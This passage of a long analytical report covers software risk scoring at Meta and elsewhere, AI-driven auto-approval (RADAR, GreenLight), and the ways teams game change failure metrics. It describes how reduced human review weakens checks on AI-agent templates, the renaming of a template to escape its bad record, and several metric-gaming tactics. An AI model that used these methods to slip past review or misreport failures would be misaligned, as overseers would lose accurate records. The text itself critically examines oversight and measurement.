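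Two of the study's results fit this suspicion. Logistic regression, which is bad at memorizing particular combinations of values, had an F1 of only 0.145 with the same features. And when the researchers trained XGBoost on one group of features at a time, the file-level features gave an F1 of 0.809, while the size of the edit gave 0.565. Kurup and colleagues conclude that complex code is a better sign of risk than a large edit. They may be right, but distinguishing between the two explanations would require a test on commits from a later period. They list such a test as future work, although their discussion describes the cross-validation figures as results on "held-out 2024 production data". Prime Video had not yet deployed the model. The next step was to run it silently during live events and compare its forecasts with what happened.

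Smaller companies can now run similar models. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes an open-source risk scorer that uses the commit message, the code and the usual change metrics, and runs on a single graphics card with 20 gigabytes of memory. Training labels are harder to get than the hardware, since a company with 5,000 changes a year and Meta's incident rate would have only eight or nine harmful changes a year to learn from.

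### Scores that developers could not act on

Lewis, Lin and colleagues deployed an algorithm across Google to flag bug-prone files, and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, 2013).

Peters (2013), in a review of the study, recounts that the researchers prepared by showing volunteer developers the output of existing algorithms, including one that ranks files by how many bug fixes they have had. The developers wanted to know why a file was on the list, cared mostly about files that were causing trouble now, and wanted a message they could act on. The researchers adapted the ranking to meet the first two wishes, but not the third.

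Google later switched off its bug prediction tool. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes an explanation from the person who wrote Google's original post about the tool. Some developers already knew their file was prone to bugs, and those who didn't had no way to fix it. Even after a developer repaired the code, the warning stayed because the file had been buggy recently. The team also worried that these warnings would distract developers from more useful ones.

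Meta's score has the same weakness, though its review screen offers more help. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the screen shows advice to write a longer test plan, split up the change and get two reviewers. It also shows a warning that files in the same folder have caused SEVs before, which the author can do nothing about. The only explanation for the language model's part of the score is that the model predicts high risk based on the content.

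To show developers where to look, Liu and colleagues highlighted the blocks of code that received the most attention, an internal measure of how much weight the model gives each piece of text. They tested this on outage-causing changes in which engineers had marked the faulty lines. The top two blocks included a faulty line in 53.85 percent of cases and made up about 26 percent of the edited lines on average. The test was probably small, since nearly all the percentages they report are multiples of 1/26, which suggests 26 changes.

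After the highlights appeared in Meta's review tool, 55 developers responded, 48 of them negatively. People with complaints are more likely to respond, but the complaints were specific. The tool highlighted test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate. It could also highlight code that had lowered the risk score, since attention doesn't show whether a piece of text raised or lowered the score.

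Google's post suggested that bug prediction would be more useful to automated systems than to people, for example to decide which tests to run first. Meta has taken this approach. It counted 19 uses of its risk tools in 2025, including choosing tests and finding reviewers, and was extending the models to configuration changes.

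## Using risk scores to hold, route or approve changes

A company turns a risk score into a gate by picking a threshold and deciding what happens to changes on each side of it. Meta has used gates to hold back risky changes during busy periods, send them to an extra reviewer, and merge safe-looking changes that no person has read.

### Code freezes

A code freeze is a temporary ban on all but the most urgent changes. Traditionally, companies froze a separate copy of the code before a release so that work on the next version could continue. Meta's developers all work on one shared version, so a freeze there interrupts nearly everyone. The company keeps its freezes short and imposes them mainly because incidents harm more users when traffic is high, such as around Black Friday, and disrupt engineers most at weekends and on holidays.

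Mockus and colleagues recount that Meta at first blocked every change during these periods unless the author obtained an exception. Engineers objected that the ban also stopped changes to internal tools, which could not cause an outage for customers. Meta then held back only changes to code on its experts' list, and by July 2023 it was using a risk model instead.

With a risk model, Meta can choose what share of changes to hold. It runs the model on three to six months of past changes and sets the threshold at the score that, say, 10 percent of them exceeded. In the system Abreu and colleagues describe, Meta holds the riskiest 5 percent of changes at weekends and 10 or 50 percent when an outage would affect more users. A held change's author can wait for the freeze to end, rework the change to lower its score, or ask for an exception, for which there is a list of standard reasons.

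The gate's first big test was a three-day freeze in July 2023, when it stopped 26 percent of changes. Authors merged 8.8 percent of all changes anyway by giving a pre-approved reason. They appealed to managers over another 1 percent, and managers approved appeals for 0.28 percent of all changes. About 17 percent of changes had to wait up to three days.

Traffic broke records during those three days. Mockus and colleagues write in one place that there were no SEVs and in another that there were no major ones. The difference matters because one organization within Meta had 305 incident-causing changes between July and early October that year, about three a day. At that rate, three days without any SEV would be remarkable, but having no major ones might be ordinary.

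During the following winter's freeze, the gate stopped 16 percent of changes, and authors gave a reason and merged 5.7 percent anyway. Compared with the freeze a year earlier, developers merged 42 percent more changes and SEVs fell by 52 percent. SEVs per merged change therefore fell by about two-thirds (0.48 ÷ 1.42 = 0.34). This is encouraging, but there was no control group, so better testing or safer deployment tools could have produced some of the improvement.

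The gate probably doesn't explain all of the extra changes either. The experts' list would have held 27.3 percent of changes. Holding 16 percent instead lets through only about 16 percent more changes (84 ÷ 72.7 = 1.16), or at most 23 percent more counting the exceptions. Either developers submitted more changes that winter or the earlier freeze was stricter than the list alone.

The paper's abstract also says that the models could free 2 and 2.5 times as many changes, but in the body of the paper these numbers are odds ratios, not measures of how many more changes could ship. When the better model and the experts' list hold the same number of changes, the model's odds of catching one that causes an incident (60.8 to 39.2) are about 2.5 times the list's (38 to 62). Meta reports that during a partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked.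 It describes the effect on production as minimal but doesn't give the number of incidents.

Holding a change doesn't make it safer. Mockus and colleagues say that weekend freezes mainly delay incidents until weekdays, when more engineers are available to handle them. If the payout company had held its faulty change on a Friday and merged it on Monday without fixing it, the bank's next maintenance night would have caused the same failure.

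Meta also had to change the model to use it as a gate. Developers needed to know in advance whether they could merge, but in an early version the score rose as time passed and as more reviewers joined. To keep the score steady, Meta's engineers could instead use an estimate of each feature's final value. They also would not deploy a model that seemed to encourage less testing or fewer reviewers, even if it predicted well, so they looked for other features to replace the ones that gave that impression.

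### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta tested its next gate in a randomized trial, which avoids having to compare one year with another. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 15,794 changes that scored in the riskiest 5 percent over five weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 7,981 to ordinary review and 7,813 to a new procedure.

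Under the new procedure, Meta's software added a reviewer who had recently worked with the author or on the same files. It warned the author if they tried to merge the change while the score was still high and neither this reviewer nor another highly recommended one had approved it. The author could bypass the warning by giving a brief reason.

Authors could clear the flag by getting approval from the extra reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a plan for undoing the change safely, such as putting it behind a feature flag. Neither step necessarily removes a fault. An extra reviewer of the payout change might have shared the developer's mistaken belief about the error code, and a feature flag only makes a failure quicker to stop. Authors could also avoid the extra review by reworking the change until its score fell below the threshold.

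| Outcome | New procedure compared with ordinary review |
| --- | --- |
| Changes whose final version scored below the threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +0.97% |
| Time from submission to merging | +0.45% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No significant difference |

These are relative differences, so if 20 percent of changes under ordinary review ended below the threshold, about 22 percent did so under the new procedure. The 0.45 percent applies to the whole period from submission to merging, including the author's own revisions, although the paper's abstract calls it reviewing time. For a change that takes two days, 0.45 percent is 13 minutes.

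The trial did not measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score is only a model's output and may not mean fewer incidents. The rise in abandoned changes is also hard to interpret, because their authors may have dropped dangerous changes or given up on useful ones.

Even if the researchers had counted incidents, they could have detected only a large effect. In Meta's 2023 test data, about 0.9 percent of the riskiest 5 percent of changes caused an incident. At that rate, the trial, with roughly 7,900 changes in each group, would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to about 0.5 percent. Detecting a one-tenth reduction in the incident rate would take about 164,000 changes in each group.

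A second trial suggests that the warning may have mattered more than the choice of reviewer. Engineers had complained that the extra reviewers often weren't the right people, so Meta built a better system for choosing them and compared it with the old one on 5,372 changes. Both groups had the same warning. The reviewers recommended by the new system commented 9.94 percent more and accepted 7.77 percent more changes, but there was no significant difference in the number of changes that ended below the threshold or the number that authors abandoned. The trial lasted only two weeks, so it could have missed a small benefit.

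### RADAR: merging changes that nobody has read

Extra review takes time, and Meta's reviewers are already falling behind. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of that increase. The average change also roughly doubled in length. In response, Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which looks for low-risk changes and merges them without a human reviewer.

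Many of these changes come from RACER, an AI tool that does routine work such as deleting unused code and fixing broken tests. Each kind of task has a runbook, Meta's term for a template with instructions for the AI agent. RADAR accepts changes from a runbook only if, over the previous 60 days, its changes caused no incidents and engineers reverted few of them and rejected few in review. The runbook must also have produced a minimum number of merged changes.

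Adams and colleagues don't publish that minimum, although the value of a record without incidents depends on it. In Meta's 2023 test data, 0.17 percent of changes caused an incident. A template with that risk has a 71 percent chance of causing no incidents in 200 changes (0.9983²⁰⁰). Meta would need to see about 1,760 changes without an incident to be reasonably confident that a template is safer than average. Reverts and rejections should expose a bad template sooner if they are more common than incidents. Meta also limits how many changes RADAR can merge from one template in a day, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with strong records, and permanently bars some templates that have caused incidents.

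A change from an eligible template then has to pass three layers of checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that exclude open-source code and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. The second is the risk score, which must normally place the change among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if its template is on a list of trusted ones.

In the last layer, a language model checks the code for signs of safety, such as edits that only change formatting or remove unused code, and signs of risk, such as logic errors and security holes. It approves the change only if it finds no sign of risk and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. An approved change merges after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject it. A change that fails at any layer goes to a human reviewer.

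Some changes take other routes. For tools that make mechanical edits without AI, such as reorganizing import statements, Meta can approve the tool once instead of checking each edit. A change written by a person must by default be among the safest 5 percent before its developer can merge it and have a colleague review it later. If it also meets stricter criteria, it can skip human review entirely. Each organization within Meta can set its own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that the risk score has effectively no influence. RADAR's results therefore provide evidence about the combination of checks, but little about the score alone.

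RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that its revert rate is one-third that of other changes and its incident rate is one-fiftieth.

Both rates use the changes RADAR reviewed as the denominator, which may include some that never merged and so could not have failed. Dividing by only the 331,720 merged changes would make the rates about 1.6 times as high, but still only about half and one-thirtieth of the corresponding rates for other changes.

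### Why RADAR's failure rates are so low

RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so they should fail less often than the rest whether or not a person reads them. In Meta's 2023 test, the half of changes that the best model scored as safest contained only 11.5 percent of the incident-causing ones. Their incident rate was therefore about an eighth of the other half's (11.5 ÷ 88.5 = 0.13), without any change in how people reviewed them. RADAR adds several more filters and handles many simple maintenance tasks, so selection could explain most, and perhaps all, of the difference in incidents.

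To judge whether removing the human reviewer is safe, we would need to know how often the same changes would have failed if a person had read them. Meta could randomly send some of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and compare the results. Adams and colleagues did not do this, and they say their comparison is not a causal estimate. The closest evidence they give is an unclearly worded footnote, which seems to mean that experts who manually reviewed the incidents thought a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

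In its conclusion, the paper is less cautious and says that Meta raised the risk limit from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent "without degrading safety". But the paper gives only overall revert and incident ratios, not separate figures from before and after the switch. The newly admitted changes could have failed much more often than the earlier ones without the overall figures showing it.

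Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that their counts miss faults that engineers repair without declaring an incident, include some precautionary reverts, and may attribute a failure to the wrong change when several are merged close together. Precautionary reverts could make RADAR look better or worse, depending on which changes engineers tend to undo first. Unrecorded faults could be a bigger problem for RADAR if engineers are slower to suspect a change that none of them has read.

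RADAR probably saves a lot of time, but one of the paper's figures for this can't be right. The paper reports that the median time to close a change is "over 330%" lower than with human review, but a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. Presumably human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

The PyTorch project, which develops an open-source machine-learning library, now also lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers. The tool, GreenLight, is an open-source version of RADAR, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-checking company Sonar have described similar systems that leave risky changes to people.

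### How a gate distorts the next model's training data

Companies retrain risk models as their code changes, but when a gate prevents incidents, the new training data understate the risk. Suppose the payout company's model correctly gives each of 1,000 changes to the retry rules a 2 percent risk, so 20 would cause incidents without extra review. The gate sends every change above 1.5 percent to an extra reviewer. Reviewers find 15 of the 20 faults, developers repair them, and only five changes cause incidents. A model retrained on these results gives such changes a 0.5 percent risk, so they no longer get an extra review, and the next 1,000 cause 20 incidents.

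*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses this problem for settings such as healthcare, where a risk score can lead doctors to treat a patient before the predicted harm occurs. If the treatment works, the patient's record looks like that of someone who was never in danger.

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can only find out whether defendants would return for trial by releasing them.

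Holding a change makes it harder to learn whether it would have failed. If the author abandons it, nobody finds out. If the author repairs it, the company sees only how the repaired version performs. If the change waits until Monday, the company sees only how it performs with Monday's traffic and staffing. The silent trial that Kurup and colleagues plan at Amazon Prime Video has this last problem, because changes that the company blocks during a match will go live later, under ordinary traffic. Their results won't show whether they would have been safe during the match.

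Meta's comparison of risk models may have a similar bias. The test data began in July 2023, when Meta was already using a regression model to hold risky changes at weekends. Any failures that this gate prevented are missing from the data. A regression is probably good at predicting those failures, so the test may understate how well the regression performs relative to the language models. The bias is probably small, because the gate held few changes outside freezes.

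Approving changes automatically can distort the data too. *Building Defect Prediction Models by Online Learning Considering Defect Overlooking* (2024) studied models that keep learning from test results. When such a model predicts that a piece of code has no defects, testers run fewer tests on it. They may then miss a defect and record the code as sound, and the model trains on that incorrect record. Recall fell by more than 10 percent when testers had at least a 60 percent chance of overlooking a defect. The proposed remedy is to treat all code as defective at first, so that it all gets full testing.

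RADAR is less exposed to this problem, since a serious incident will usually be noticed no matter who reviewed the code. But its 60-day record also counts rejections by human reviewers. As RADAR merges more of a template's changes, people review fewer of them, so a low rejection rate becomes weaker evidence that the template is good.

A company can get less biased data by exempting a random sample of risky changes from the gate. Meta did this in its reviewer trial, where 7,981 high-scoring changes went through ordinary review. The outcomes of those changes would show how often such changes fail without the new procedure. At the 2023 rate, about nine of every 1,000 exempted changes would cause an incident, and the gate might have prevented some of these incidents. That risk may be acceptable in an ordinary week, but it is much harder to justify on Black Friday.

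## How teams lower the number without lowering failures

Gates and targets give people a reason to care about the number itself. A developer whose change has a risk score just above a threshold wants a lower score, and a manager whose bonus depends on the change failure rate wants a lower rate. Both could get what they want by making the software safer or by gaming, which means improving a measure without improving what it stands for.

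Finster's *How DevOps teams are using—and abusing—DORA metrics* gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A failure rate is informative as long as it changes mainly because failures do. Once pay or reputation depends on the rate, people look for easier ways to lower it than preventing failures.

Science has the same problem with the h-index, which scores researchers by how many of their papers are cited often. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* (2023) reports that as the h-index became popular, the number of co-authors, the citations per paper and the share of self-citations all rose. These trends may have other causes too, but each can raise an h-index without any paper getting better.

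It is hard to know how common gaming is among software teams, because a company that hides its failures is unlikely to publish a study of how it does so. Systematic studies of how companies reclassify incidents and confirmed cases with dates are both hard to find. Most of the evidence is testimony from practitioners or inference from how the measures work.

### Leaving failures out of the count

Many tools count a failure only if somebody has declared an incident, so the easiest way to lower the rate is not to declare one. Great Circle (2026), the site of an incident management consultant, says that when leaders set a target for fewer incidents, engineers stop declaring the marginal ones and go back to fixing "spicy bugs" quietly. This is a practitioner's account with no named company or counts, but it is easy to believe because a person usually decides whether to declare an incident.

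Great Circle also reports that when companies get better at handling incidents, their incident count usually rises in the first few months, because staff start declaring problems they used to fix informally. Datadog keeps its threshold for declaring an incident low so that its engineers get regular practice. The team in the earlier example had 12 failures in 100 deployments but declared incidents for only three, so its incident-based failure rate is 3 percent. If it starts declaring all 12, the rate rises to 12 percent, and a manager who rewards low rates would penalize the team for reporting honestly.

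People also declare incidents that aren't emergencies. In another article, Great Circle (2026) describes a product manager who declares one to get leaders to look at a long-neglected problem, and an engineer who declares one because it is easier than asking for an exception to a deployment freeze. An incident count can therefore be too high or too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

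If a target covers only serious incidents, a team can meet it by lowering an incident's severity. There is good evidence that teams have a motive to do this, but little evidence that they do it. Grafana Labs' *Why you should embrace more incidents (seriously!)* (2025) gives a hypothetical example, in which an engineer who wants a promotion and has a target for top-severity incidents downgrades one or handles it where managers won't see it. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean* is better evidence, because the consultancy studies incidents inside companies. It found that severity can determine whether customers are owed a refund, whether anyone reviews the incident afterwards, and whether a manager gets the budget to hire. It calls severity levels "negotiable constructs" and suggests checking whether bonuses depend on them, but describes no case of someone lowering a severity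 to earn a bonus.

A downgrade on its own is not suspicious. Under the rules in GitLab's *Data Team Incident Management*, as under PagerDuty's, staff who are unsure of the level start with the higher one, so a team that follows them will have many downgrades. Downgrades would be more suspicious if many of them landed just below the level that counts towards the target, came at the end of the quarter, or were recorded without new facts about the harm.

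A team can also lower its failure rate by repairing faults through ordinary releases. DORA's measure covers deployments that need immediate repair, so if the team waits for the next planned release, or includes the fix in a new feature, there is no rollback or hotfix to count. Waiting is often the right decision for a minor fault. It becomes gaming if the target makes the team wait longer than it otherwise would, which leaves customers worse off than they would be without the target. This method is an inference from DORA's definition.

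The last way to lower the count is to blame failures on something outside the team's control. The payout company could blame its failed payouts on the bank's maintenance, which would sound reasonable because the bank was offline. This kind of gaming is especially hard to prove because teams often disagree honestly about causes.

The closest thing to a documented case is from Amazon. In March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on the company's retail site, an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon disputes the reporting. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, the company said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate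 advice, not faulty AI-written code. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, and it would not have changed Amazon's total number of failures. But edits like it would lower any failure rate the company calculated for AI-assisted changes alone.

### Adding deployments to the total

The other way to lower the rate is to raise its denominator, the number of deployments. Suppose the team with 12 failures in 100 deployments gets a target of 5 percent. It could prevent seven failures, or it could make 140 extra deployments that can't fail, such as corrections to code comments, since 12 ÷ 240 is also 5 percent. With an automated pipeline, the extra deployments would take very little work.

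Splitting real changes has the same effect and is harder to notice. Suppose a change has a 10 percent chance of failing because one line in it may be wrong. The developer splits it into five deployments. One of them contains the doubtful line and the other four are harmless, so the chance of a failure is still 10 percent, but the expected failure rate is now 0.10 ÷ 5, or 2 percent. If the team does this with 100 such changes, the figures look like this:

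| | Deployed whole | Split into five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments | 100 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Change failure rate | 10% | 2% |
| Failures per original change | 10% | 10% |

There is little evidence that teams do this on purpose. lawzava's *DORA Metrics* (2022), a personal blog post, warns that engineers will split their pull requests into "meaningless fragments" once deployment frequency affects their bonuses. That is a prediction about deployment frequency, although splitting would also improve the change failure rate.

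Splitting a change into smaller ones can be either gaming or good engineering. DORA tells teams to make each change as small as possible. Harvey explains that small changes are easier to reason about, to move through the delivery process and to recover from when they fail. Splitting also reduces risk if a reviewer notices a doubtful line among 20 that they would have missed among 100. Amazon introduces a new data format in two deployments, which makes a safe rollback possible.

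To tell which it is, a manager could start with figures that splitting can't change by itself. If smaller deployments are helping, the team should have fewer failures for the same amount of finished work, or its failures should affect fewer users or end sooner. If the failure rate drops to a fifth and all of these figures stay the same, the team is only dividing the same number of failures by more deployments.

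The deployments are also evidence of whether a split is useful. In a useful split, the team can test each part separately, watch it in production before releasing the next, and undo it without undoing the others. A team that deploys five fragments within ten minutes and checks once at the end loses most of these benefits. It is also a bad sign if the splitting began the week the manager announced the target, though the announcement may just have prompted the team to take DORA's advice.

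LeadDev's *Are DORA metrics right for your team?* (2024) describes what looks like a real improvement at the insurer Liberty Mutual. A team that regularly reviewed its DORA metrics found a bottleneck, switched to test-driven development (writing the tests before the code) and significantly reduced its change failure rate. The article gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how much the team gained. Unlike correcting 140 comments, though, better testing could prevent failures.

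### Writing for the risk model

The author of a change controls much of the input to its risk score. In the regression that Mockus and colleagues describe, a change scores higher if it edits more lines or more files, and lower if its test plan is longer. Meta's later language model also takes the test plan as input. An author who wants a lower score could paste in a longer plan without running any more tests, or divide a risky change into several that each stay under the threshold.

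Long test plans probably predicted safety in Meta's past data because careful developers wrote them. If developers start writing long plans to lower their risk scores, careless ones will write them too, and length will predict much less. Meta refuses to deploy a model that seems to reward less testing, which removes the worst incentives, but developers can still imitate good habits to get a better score.

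In Meta's randomized trial of extra review, authors reworked flagged changes to get them below the threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues treat the lower scores as confirmation that the risk fell, despite their own caveat about this measure. They also warn that the reasons authors give for bypassing the warning may be "strategic". None of this shows that the edits were cosmetic. The advice on Meta's review screen is to split up the change and write a longer test plan, so an author gaming the score may do the same things as one following the advice.

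Meta could use incident rates to check whether edits made during review lower risk as much as they lower scores. It could compare changes whose scores fell from high to low during review with changes that had the same low scores from the start. If the reworked changes had a higher incident rate, the edits had lowered the scores by more than the risk. Incidents are so rare that this comparison would need many thousands of changes.

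### Targets and the work that nobody counts

DORA advises companies not to set its metrics as goals. Harvey lists doing so first among the common pitfalls and gives the example of a company ordering every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year. Harvey wants a team to discuss what slows it down, commit to fixing the worst bottleneck, and track more specific measures, such as how long reviews take. Teams should also try to improve on their own past results rather than compete with each other. But Finster sees many companies write "improve DORA metrics" into their formal objectives and rank teams by the results.

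LeadDev suggests celebrating the teams that have improved the most, which is kinder than ranking them. But failure rates for small numbers of deployments vary widely by chance, so the most improved team will often be one that had an unlucky quarter followed by an ordinary one. A team could also appear to improve by recording every failure in the first quarter and only the worst ones in the second.

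Rewarding a single number can also draw effort away from work the number doesn't measure, even if nobody cheats. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1991 in their work on "multitask" jobs, where an employer can measure only some of the work. A school, for example, can measure its pupils' test scores but not their curiosity. If it pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test skills and less on everything else.

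Suppose a developer has 40 hours a week. Some go to work that lowers the failure rate, such as testing a change before it ships. The rest go to work that no metric records, such as tracing a rounding error that has been overcharging customers for months, or helping another team. The company would like 20 hours of each. Its pay formula is

pay = salary + b × hours' worth of measured results

If the developer finds both kinds of work equally tiring, moving one hour to the measured kind adds b to their pay and takes no extra effort, so they will move all 40 hours for any b above zero. If b is zero, the developer has no reason to refuse the split the company wants. In practice, most developers care about work that nobody measures, and the fortieth hour of testing achieves less than the first, so a small bonus will shift only some of their hours. A larger bonus will shift more.

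Here the failure rate falls because the software fails less often, so this isn't gaming, but the company may still lose more than it gains. Engineers may also stop volunteering for risky migrations, since turning down hard work is another honest way to get a low failure rate. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when the unmeasured work matters enough, an employer can do better with a flat salary than with a bonus for the measured work. They also suggest giving measured and unmeasured work to different people.

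There is still a good case for some targets, because a team under pressure to ship features tends to postpone reliability work, and a target gives its engineers an argument for doing that work now. Adaptive Capacity Labs met managers who kept producing incident charts they didn't believe in, because the charts were "blessed political ammunition" for work other than new features. Removing official targets also doesn't remove the incentives if the people who decide promotions can still see the dashboard.

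Companies may do better to set targets for actions that teams control. Great Circle points out that fire departments set targets for how quickly they dispatch a crew, leave the station and drive to the fire, but not for how quickly they put it out, because that depends on the fire. A software company could likewise set a target for how quickly on-call engineers answer a page, but not for how long a repair takes. *Evaluation of software impact designed for biomedical research* makes a similar exception for yes-or-no practices, such as whether researchers have published their code. A company could require every deployment to go through a canary or have a tested rollback. People can still comply in name only, for example by answering a page and going back to sleep, but that is easier to detect than a failure the team never recorded.

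By this reasoning, the change failure rate is a poor target. It depends heavily on the kind of work and on luck, and the people who would be rewarded for a low rate usually decide what counts as a failure. But neither Harvey nor Great Circle offers a controlled comparison of teams with and without targets, so the argument rests on incentives and practitioners' experience.

### Testing the countermeasures

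Each of the usual safeguards works against some methods of gaming and misses others.

| Method | Evidence that teams do it | Check most likely to expose it | Check likely to miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not declaring an incident | Practitioner testimony | Audit of deployments with no recorded failure | Independent classification |
| Lowering the severity | Testimony that people negotiate severity; no confirmed case of gaming | Independent classification | Audit of deployments with no recorded failure |
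| Repairing through an ordinary release | Inference | Audit of deployments with no recorded failure | Deployment rework rate |
| Blaming an outside cause | Inference; one disputed press report of an edited document | Independent classification | Deployment rework rate, if nobody shipped a hotfix |
| Trivial or split deployments | Inference; for splitting, one blogger's prediction | Failures per week | Deployment frequency, lead time and rework rate |
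| Cosmetic edits to lower a risk score | Inference; documented that authors rework changes | Later incidents among reworked changes | The new score |

Harvey's advice to use several metrics in tension is sound, but DORA's own metrics are in little tension when a team splits its deployments. Replacing one large deployment with five small ones will raise deployment frequency and probably shorten lead time. It will also lower the failure rate and the rework rate, because both are shares of all deployments. A manager looking at these four metrics would see only improvement, even though the number of failures per week had not fallen. A team can lower that number by shipping less, so the number needs to be paired with a measure of finished work.

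The rework rate is more useful for detecting hidden failures. Alenezi values it because it can catch defects that reach production without making a deployment fail at once. But if a company counts only repairs that follow a declared incident, as Harvey's definition implies, both rates will miss failures that nobody declares. DORA's survey catches some of these failures by counting every unplanned fix for a bug that users can see, but it still misses repairs that wait for a planned release.

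RADAR, Meta's system for merging low-risk changes without human review, keeps a separate record for each template that produces AI-written changes. Adams and colleagues note that if two templates make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR will block only that one. A team could in principle escape a bad record by copying the template under a new name. However, RADAR also requires a template to have a minimum number of merged changes, which makes this much less attractive because the copy starts with none.

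Another kind of pairing compares logs with what people say. *EngThrive* (2026), a framework for measuring developers' work, compares automatic records of how developers spend their time with a survey on how easily they can get work done. A gap between the two is a sign of problems missing from the records. The same comparison could work for failures. If a team's logs show a 3 percent failure rate and its members anonymously estimate 10 percent, somebody should find out why. The comparison will work less well once staff learn that a high estimate brings an investigation.

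*EngThrive* also replaces the usual failure rate with the amount of forward-looking work a team completes relative to the disruptions it causes. Splitting deployments no longer improves a team's score. But somebody has to decide what counts as forward-looking, and disruptions that nobody records are still left out of the score.

Independent classification means that someone outside the team decides how severe an incident was and what caused it. This helps even when everyone is honest. For example, a team at Microsoft was wrongly sure that its update had not caused a set of failures. GitLab's *Incident Review* assigns a "Bar Raiser" to approve each review as complete. This protects against gaming only if that person gains nothing from a low count. A company could test its classifiers by having two of them rate the same incidents without seeing the team's ratings, then checking how often they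 agree.

A classifier can assess only the incidents that somebody declared, which limits this safeguard. A strict classifier may make this worse by making it riskier for a team to declare an incident. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, replaced its severity levels with types of incident. This leaves less to negotiate, although people could still argue over the type if one type brought more scrutiny than another.

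Only an audit looks for unreported failures. An auditor takes a random sample of deployments that look clean and checks evidence that the team doesn't control, such as error rates, customer complaints, feature flag history and later fixes. In the team with 100 deployments and three declared failures, nine of the 97 deployments that look clean also failed. A random sample of 40 would contain about four of those nine. The auditor would then estimate 97 × 4 ÷ 40, or about ten, hidden failures and a total failure rate of about 13 percent, close to the true 12 percent. The sample is small, so the real number could easily be half or twice the estimate, but even the low end would show that the reported 3 percent was too low.

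Auditing 40 deployments at half an hour each takes 20 hours, which is practical once a quarter but not every week. If the company punishes a team for each hidden failure the audit finds, engineers have a reason to leave less evidence next time. The company would probably learn more by correcting the rate and asking why nobody had declared the incidents.

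## What failure and revert rates show about AI-authored changes

Teams that use more AI tend to report less stable software, but that doesn't show whether AI-written changes are more likely to fail than human-written ones. Researchers have compared the two directly in company logs and in the public histories of open-source projects. They count different events, such as reverts, follow-up fixes and later edits to the new lines, and reach different answers.

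### DORA's surveys and a worked example

DORA's 2024 survey had about 3,000 respondents. For every 25 percent increase in AI adoption, throughput fell by 1.5 percent and stability by 7.2 percent, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. Stability combined the answers about failures and rework, so the change failure rate did not necessarily rise by 7.2 percentage points.

In the 2025 survey, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) reported in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that higher AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput, but still with lower stability. Harvey told TechTarget that the researchers had switched to standardized effects, which measure a difference relative to how much respondents vary. The 2024 and 2025 estimates are therefore in different units, so comparing them can't show whether the link between AI adoption and instability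 has weakened.

These surveys measure how much people use AI and how often their deployments fail, but not which changes AI wrote. Harvey and DeBellis blame the instability on a growing volume of changes in organizations with weak testing and slow feedback. Instability could rise this way even if each AI-written change were as safe as a human one, because a deployment with more changes is more likely to fail.

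DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to estimating the return on investment in AI tools, reuses the 2025 survey results. Of the ten outcomes that DORA linked to AI adoption, the effect on instability was the second largest, after individual effectiveness. The guide calls the rise in instability temporary, part of a "J-Curve" in which performance dips after a company adopts a new tool and later recovers. The recovery is a forecast, since AI adoption was associated with higher instability in both years and neither survey followed the same teams over time.

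The guide also includes a worked example in which DORA assumes that an imaginary company's change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent after it adopts AI. Before AI, the company makes 50 deployments a year, and each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so downtime costs $1 million a year. With AI, it makes 56 deployments and downtime costs $1.344 million. DORA explains that the extra $344,000 arises "because we assumed the CFR would go up". Readers can enter their own failure rates in the accompanying calculator.

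### Where the 242 percent figure comes from

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), attributes a much more alarming result to DORA's guide, a 242 percent rise in incidents per pull request. It also reports that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60 percent, and lists both figures alongside the assumed rise from 5 to 6 percent.

Both incident figures, a 242.7 percent rise in incidents per pull request and a 57.9 percent rise in monthly incidents, come from Faros, the engineering data vendor. The confusion may have started with Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, a page about DORA's report that also has a table of Faros' own results.

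Faros used records from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams, all at organizations that use its platform. It compared each organization's period of lowest AI adoption with its period of highest adoption, so the difference also reflects anything else that changed between them, such as new products or better incident reporting.

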